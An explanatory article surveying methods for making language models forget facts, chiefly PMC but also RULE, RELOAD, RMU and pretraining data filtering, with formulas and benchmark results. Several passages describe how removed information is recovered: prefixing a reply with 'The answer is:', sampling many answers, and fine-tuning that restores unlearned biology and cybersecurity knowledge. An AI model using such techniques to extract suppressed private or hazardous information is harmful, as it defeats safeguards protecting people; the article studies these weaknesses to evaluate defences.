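The next round samples from the updated model. If $y$ is the original answer and $x$ a new one, the score is

$$r(x) = 1 - \text{ROUGE-L}(x, y)$$

Suppose the original answer was "John Doe works as a carpenter". "John Doe works as a cook" repeats five of its six words and scores 0.17. "No idea" and "He builds staircases" both score 1, because neither shares any words with the original.

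Scholten and colleagues write the whole procedure as an objective for the next version of the model:

$$p_{t+1} = \arg\max_{p}\;\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(q,x)\,\sim\,\text{retain}}\bigl[\log p(x \mid q)\bigr] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{q\,\sim\,\text{forget}}\bigl[\log p(\hat{x} \mid q)\bigr]$$

The first term preserves the retained material, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. In the second, $\hat{x}$ is the answer chosen from $n$ samples $x_1, \dots, x_n$ of the current model $p_t$. The theory makes this choice at random, with probabilities that depend on the scores:

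$$\Pr[\hat{x} = x_i] = \frac{e^{r(x_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r(x_j)/\tau}}$$

The lower the temperature $\tau$, the more often the best answer is chosen. In their experiments, the researchers always chose the best answer, or the earliest of the best if several tied.

### How quickly the answer disappears

An idealised example shows how strong this selection is. Suppose that 80 percent of the model's answers reveal Doe's trade and score 0, that all the others score 1, and that training makes the model match the chosen answers exactly. The best of five answers reveals the trade only if all five do. After one round, the share of revealing answers is $0.8^5$, or about 33 percent, and after two rounds it is about 0.4 percent. If $s_0$ is the share at the start, the share after $t$ rounds is

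$$s_t = s_0^{\,n^t}$$

The table shows the percentage of revealing answers for three starting points, with five samples per round.

| At the start | After 1 round | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 33 | 0.4 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 99 | 95 | 78 | 28 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Random choice with $\tau = 1$ would lower the share much more slowly, from 80 to about 66 percent in the first round. Scholten and colleagues found that lower temperatures improved forgetting without affecting the model's other abilities.

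Their convergence theorem covers the random version. It assumes that the original model gives some answer with the maximum score $r^*$ a probability above zero. It also assumes that no errors arise from finite samples or from the limits of the network. Then, for every question in the forget set,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{r(x)}\bigr] \to e^{r^*} \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Var}\bigl[e^{r(x)}\bigr] \to 0$$

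so that in the limit every answer has the maximum score. The proof rests on the fact that each round multiplies an answer's probability by a factor that depends on how its score compares with those of its competitors. In the example with $\tau = 1$, this factor is about 1.7 for answers that don't reveal the trade, which raises their share from 20 to 34 percent. Multiplication can't raise a probability of zero, which is why the theorem needs a better answer to exist at the start.

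In practice, the model also has to produce the better answer during sampling. An answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has only about a 1 percent chance of ever appearing if the model samples five answers in each of 20 passes through the data. Phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft, needed at least ten samples per question to reach the maximum score, and with ten it got there only in the eighth pass. With fewer samples, it settled on answers with lower scores. Sampling at a higher temperature produced more unusual answers and better forgetting, but at temperatures above 1.5 the model became less useful.

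The theorem is about the score, so it guarantees only that the model stops using its original wording. A model that always answers "He builds staircases" meets this guarantee as well as one that always answers "No idea".

### Results on three models

Scholten and colleagues tested whether PMC could make models forget 20 invented authors from the TOFU benchmark. They used Phi-1.5, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-3-12b-it, and compared PMC with six other methods, including gradient ascent, NPO, DPO and "I don't know" training. They tried 100 combinations of settings for each method. They ran each combination five times on the two smaller models but only once on Gemma, where they left out DPO and NPO because these needed too much computation. On all three models, at a given level of performance on retained material, PMC produced answers about the removed authors that overlapped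 least with the correct ones.

The forgetting score is 100 percent when the answers share no words with the correct ones, so even a model that never learned the facts can score well below that. Before reading anything about the invented authors, Llama scored 75 percent, Gemma 66 and Phi 58, because even a wrong answer repeats the author's name and some ordinary words. Llama's chosen answers lost nearly all overlap with the original ones within 50 training steps. The researchers report that this model typically ended up writing nothing in reply to the forbidden questions, which their score doesn't penalise. An empty answer reveals none of the forbidden content, but it does show a user that someone has treated the question specially.

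In other cases the models ended up producing invented facts, gibberish or general refusals such as "There is no public information", although the score didn't specifically reward refusals. The researchers hypothesize that the model falls back on these phrases because they are so common in ordinary training text. An invented answer could cause a new problem for Doe, since describing him as a cook is still a claim about a private person.

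General ability changed little, except that Phi did worse on easy science questions. The table gives each model's accuracy in percent before any training on TOFU and after PMC, so some of the loss may come from the TOFU training that preceded unlearning.

| Model | ARC-Easy (science) | ARC-Challenge (harder science) | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 76.2 → 68.9 | 44.6 → 42.8 | 41.7 → 40.6 |
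| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 73.8 → 72.3 | 43.7 → 43.4 | 60.4 → 59.2 |
| Gemma-3-12b-it | 83.5 → 84.2 | 60.8 → 60.3 | 71.5 → 69.3 |

These figures describe the finished models. During training, performance on the retained material dropped sharply in the pass when the answers collapsed, then recovered quickly. On one NVIDIA H200 processor, 20 passes took about 40 minutes for Phi and about 20 minutes for Llama, and ten passes took about 200 minutes for Gemma. PMC was slower than the other methods on Phi and comparable to them on the two larger models. Llama's training was fast partly because the model ended its answers immediately, which left little text to generate.

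The researchers ran their leakage test on the Llama model, sampling 100 answers per question. Even the 0.4 percent share in the idealised example would show up in about 31 percent of such sets of 100. PMC leaked much less than DPO and NPO. It also held up when the researchers began the reply with "The answer is:", which had brought back the missing information after "I don't know" training. They attribute this to the new samples in every pass, which they say change the model's answers more thoroughly than one fixed reply does. A simpler explanation may be that the model has learned to end its answer immediately and does the same after those three words. An attacker would also gain little from asking 100 times if the model's answers hardly vary.

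PMC also avoided the side effects seen with NPO. In unrelated Wikipedia text, the probabilities of words from the forget set neither rose nor fell systematically, and the correct option in a multiple-choice question didn't stand out as the least likely. These tests used Phi and the leakage tests used Llama. Both used a single training run per method.

### Whether PMC really needs no target

Scholten and colleagues write that PMC does not need the correct answers and so avoids updates that might reinforce them. In the blog post, they go further and say that PMC "doesn't need to touch the sensitive data during unlearning". This claim is too strong, because private information still enters the procedure in several places.

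The question includes Doe's name and the kind of fact to remove. Computing the score requires the model's original answer, so the developer must store it throughout training. If the model knows the secret, this stored answer is practically the secret. Before unlearning, the three models' answers about the authors to be removed overlapped with the correct ones by 92 to 99 percent.

The early samples may also contain the secret. In the idealised first round, a third of the chosen answers call Doe a carpenter, and the model trains on them with the ordinary next-token loss. Each of these examples on its own makes the revealing answer more likely. Treating the two kinds of answer as two tokens, the average change in the logit of the revealing one is proportional to its share among the chosen answers minus its current probability:

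$$0.33 - 0.80 = -0.47$$

So the model becomes less likely to reveal the trade even though a third of its training examples do. The effect depends on whether the revealing answer appears more or less often in training than the model would already give it. PMC selects against that answer, so it appears less often.

Unlike the push from gradient ascent, this one weakens as the revealing answer disappears, which fits the finding that the correct option didn't end up conspicuously unlikely. The push from "I don't know" training weakens in the same way, so this can't explain why PMC did better when the reply began with "The answer is:". The early samples might explain it. If all five start with "John Doe works as a", the best is one that names another trade, and training on it changes the prediction exactly where "carpenter" would appear.

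Scholten and colleagues reply that the model quickly moves away from such early samples and that later training no longer exposes it to the secret. They also note that a developer often doesn't know which documents the model learned a fact from, or no longer has access to them. PMC can still work in those cases because it needs only the question and the model.

This helps when someone asks for the removal of a fact that the model never learned. If Doe asks a company to remove his birthplace, PMC doesn't train on the true birthplace unless the model happens to generate it. But if the model wrongly gives his birthplace as Leeds, training it not to answer "Leeds" could also make the correct town somewhat more likely, along with every other town.

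Scholten and colleagues tried a different score, which rewards an answer for being unlike the others in its batch. This score doesn't need the original answer, and the Llama model kept more of its usefulness with it. After reading the model's answers, the researchers believe it had forgotten the facts, but they say confirming this would take a more thorough evaluation.

Outside question answering, PMC needs more of the sensitive text. To make a model forget a set of BBC news articles, the researchers cut each sentence at random positions, gave the model the words before the cut, and had it write the rest. The model therefore still received the text it was meant to forget, except for the endings. The first results were good, but the researchers treat this as a pilot study and draw no conclusions from it.

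The PMC paper leaves relearning and adversarial attacks for future work, and it doesn't establish whether a model after PMC resembles one that never saw the data. Its stated aim is to remove information from the model's outputs, so the results can't show whether Doe's trade is still in the weights.

### Sampling the secret in order to suppress it

Other methods also use the model's own answers but train against them. *Reveal and Release* (Xie, Teng and colleagues, 2025) prompts the model to reveal what it knows and uses its answers as the unlearning data. The developer no longer needs the original records, which may be rare or legally protected, but the training data now contains the model's version of the information to be unlearned.

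Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, deliberately look for the most revealing answers. Their measure is the expected leakage of the worst of $k$ answers, where $S_j$ is how much answer $j$ reveals:

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{1 \le j \le k} S_j\Bigr]$$

Across three benchmarks, this measure rose sharply with $k$ for nearly all the existing methods tested. One reason is that a model may give the first word of a secret a low probability but give the rest a high probability once random sampling has produced that word.

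Their remedy, RULE, samples answers from the current model in every pass through the data, adds the most revealing ones to the forget set, and trains the model to forget the enlarged set. On TOFU, a small Llama model trained this way leaked almost nothing in 128 answers. RULE needs the correct answer to judge which samples reveal it, and it repeats the secret more than ordinary unlearning does. Its success suggests that PMC may resist repeated sampling because it uses new samples in every pass, and that leaving the secret out may matter less.

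### An outside test of PMC

Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, tested PMC on a different problem. Models that write code sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist. An attacker can register one of these names and publish malicious code under it. Spracklen and colleagues tried several unlearning methods on two versions of DeepSeek-Coder, using 20 prompts for training and 40 rewordings for testing. The table gives the percentage of recommended packages that were invented and the average score on coding benchmarks.

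| Method | Invented, 7B model | Coding, 7B model | Invented, 16B model | Coding, 16B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 21.2 | 67.0 | 27.8 | 77.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 7.2 | 67.0 | 13.8 | 77.4 |
| NPO | 14.2 | 66.1 | 17.6 | 76.2 |
| PMC | 11.8 | 51.7 | 16.7 | 67.8 |
| Adaptive Unlearning | 2.6 | 68.6 | 6.1 | 73.2 |

PMC reduced the number of invented packages but damaged the models' coding ability far more than gradient ascent did. The TOFU results were the reverse, perhaps because of which tokens were trained on. Spracklen and colleagues applied gradient ascent only to the invented names, whereas on TOFU it usually lowers the probability of every word in an answer. Training against a text seems to do much less harm when it targets only the few words that matter ("carpenter" in Doe's case).

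The developers of Adaptive Unlearning, the winning method, ran the comparison themselves and had less reason to find good settings for PMC. PMC also assumes a fixed list of questions, whereas an unlimited number of prompts can lead a model to invent packages. Adaptive Unlearning trains the model not to write the invented names, and to write the real names and the surrounding code. In an early version, the researchers left the surrounding code out of the loss, and the model's coding ability deteriorated badly, so masking a token doesn't protect it.

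### Reconstructing the update without the text

*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents RELOAD, a method that lets a company delete a person's data as soon as it receives the request. Companies often process deletion requests in batches, and with ordinary unlearning they must keep the data until the batch is processed, sometimes for months. RELOAD needs the retain set and the gradient of the loss over all the training data, recorded at the end of the original training.

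The loss over all the data is the sum of the losses on its parts, so the company can recover the forget set's gradient by subtraction:

$$\nabla L(D_{\text{forget}}) = \nabla L(D_{\text{all}}) - \nabla L(D_{\text{retain}})$$

RELOAD takes a single step of gradient ascent along this difference. It can't take a second one, because the stored gradient is valid only for the original weights. Next, it computes a "knowledge value" for each weight $\theta_k$:

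$$KV_k = \frac{\bigl|\nabla_k L(D_{\text{all}}) - \nabla_k L(D_{\text{retain}})\bigr| + \epsilon}{\bigl|\nabla_k L(D_{\text{all}})\bigr| + \epsilon}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. RELOAD reinitializes the weights with the lowest values, then fine-tunes the model on the retain set. The researchers interpret a low value as a sign that the weight already fits the forgotten data well and so holds information about it. But a weight unrelated to the forgotten data could also have a low value, since changing it wouldn't affect the loss on that data either. Fine-tuning then has to repair the damage from resetting that weight.

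With RELOAD, the company no longer has the sentence about Doe, but the model's first update is the same one that gradient ascent on the sentence would have produced. Leaving the text out protects the stored data but doesn't change this step's effect on the model.

The stored gradient might also reveal training data. Newatia and colleagues argue that examples are hard to reconstruct from a gradient summed over all the training data, and that known attacks recover mostly unrecognisable images. However, if Doe's sentence is the only deletion, anyone with the stored gradient and the retain set can compute that sentence's gradient, which might be easier to decode than the sum.

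On image classifiers, RELOAD came close to full retraining. After it removed a random tenth of the training images, the model's accuracy on those images was within 0.3 percentage points of a retrained model's, compared with a gap of almost 19 points for gradient ascent. The results for language models are mixed. In removing two of TOFU's invented authors, RELOAD reached a forget quality of 0.40, so the benchmark's test couldn't distinguish the resulting model from one that had never learned about them. Gradient ascent scored 0.007. One version of NPO scored higher than RELOAD, at 0.58, but reduced the model's general ability, while RELOAD slightly improved it. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, RELOAD took eight minutes, changed 7 percent of the weights and used less than 0.025 percent of the retained data.

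With ten or twenty authors to remove, RELOAD still removed the facts but didn't restore the model's other abilities. Newatia and colleagues suspect their repair set was too small. It held at most 195 examples, fewer than the number of prompts in the larger tasks. In TOFU, two authors have 40 questions and ten have 200, so the prompts in those tasks may well have been the questions about the authors. In that case, RELOAD's language-model version would still need the names and questions, as PMC does.

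### Disturbing the internal states

RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, appeared in 2024 together with WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge. Its forget loss has no preferred or rejected words. As Reisizadeh and colleagues describe it, RMU modifies the model's internal states instead. If $h_\theta(t)$ is the internal state at token $t$ in one chosen layer, RMU minimises a weighted sum of two terms:

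$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{t\,\in\,\text{forget}} \bigl\| h_\theta(t) - c\,u \bigr\|^2, \qquad L_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{t\,\in\,\text{retain}} \bigl\| h_\theta(t) - h_{\text{ref}}(t) \bigr\|^2$$

The vector $u$ points in a fixed random direction, $c$ sets its length, and $h_{\text{ref}}$ is the state in the original model. When the model reads hazardous text, the first term pushes its internal state towards the random vector, so the later layers receive noise. The second term keeps the states for other text as they were.

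RMU therefore leaves the unwanted words out of the prediction loss, but the model still reads the unwanted text during training. To use RMU for Doe, the developer would give the model documents about him and disturb the model's internal states at every token. This wouldn't single out "carpenter" for suppression, so an attacker would probably have less reason to look for the least likely trade. The disturbance can still be noticeable, as the incoherent replies to hazardous questions showed.

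The removed knowledge can also return with further training. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) tested this on versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had been made to unlearn biology and cybersecurity. The RMU model regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on the forgotten topics, and a variant called Adaptive-RMU regained 30. Some other models regained little, but only because unlearning had ruined their general abilities, so low recovery is a good sign only if the model still works. These results show that RMU left the knowledge easy to recover, but not that RMU strengthened it.

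### Filtering the data before training

A developer can avoid most of these problems by keeping the text out of the original training data. The main study of filtering, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), removed text related to biological threats and then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. It used a list of terms to flag suspicious documents and a classifier to select which of them to discard. *Safety Pretraining* instead rewrote harmful web pages so that the model could still learn from them.

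The filtered models performed as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks. They also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material, even after 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The study also tested safeguards that developers apply after the initial training, and these failed much sooner. We would expect this difference if the filtered models lacked the knowledge, because an attacker would have to teach it from scratch.

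Filtering still requires somebody to identify the unwanted text, and the list and classifier need examples of it. But the model isn't trained on that text, so no training step could reinforce it. However, the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use dangerous information when it appeared in their context, for instance through a search tool.

Filtering would normally come too late for John Doe. Developers can filter out weapons research before training, but they can't predict which of millions of private people will later object to a sentence about their work. Once Doe asks, the developer would have to remove the sentence and retrain the model from scratch, which unlearning is meant to avoid. Even then, a model with a search tool could find Doe's trade on his own website and repeat it.
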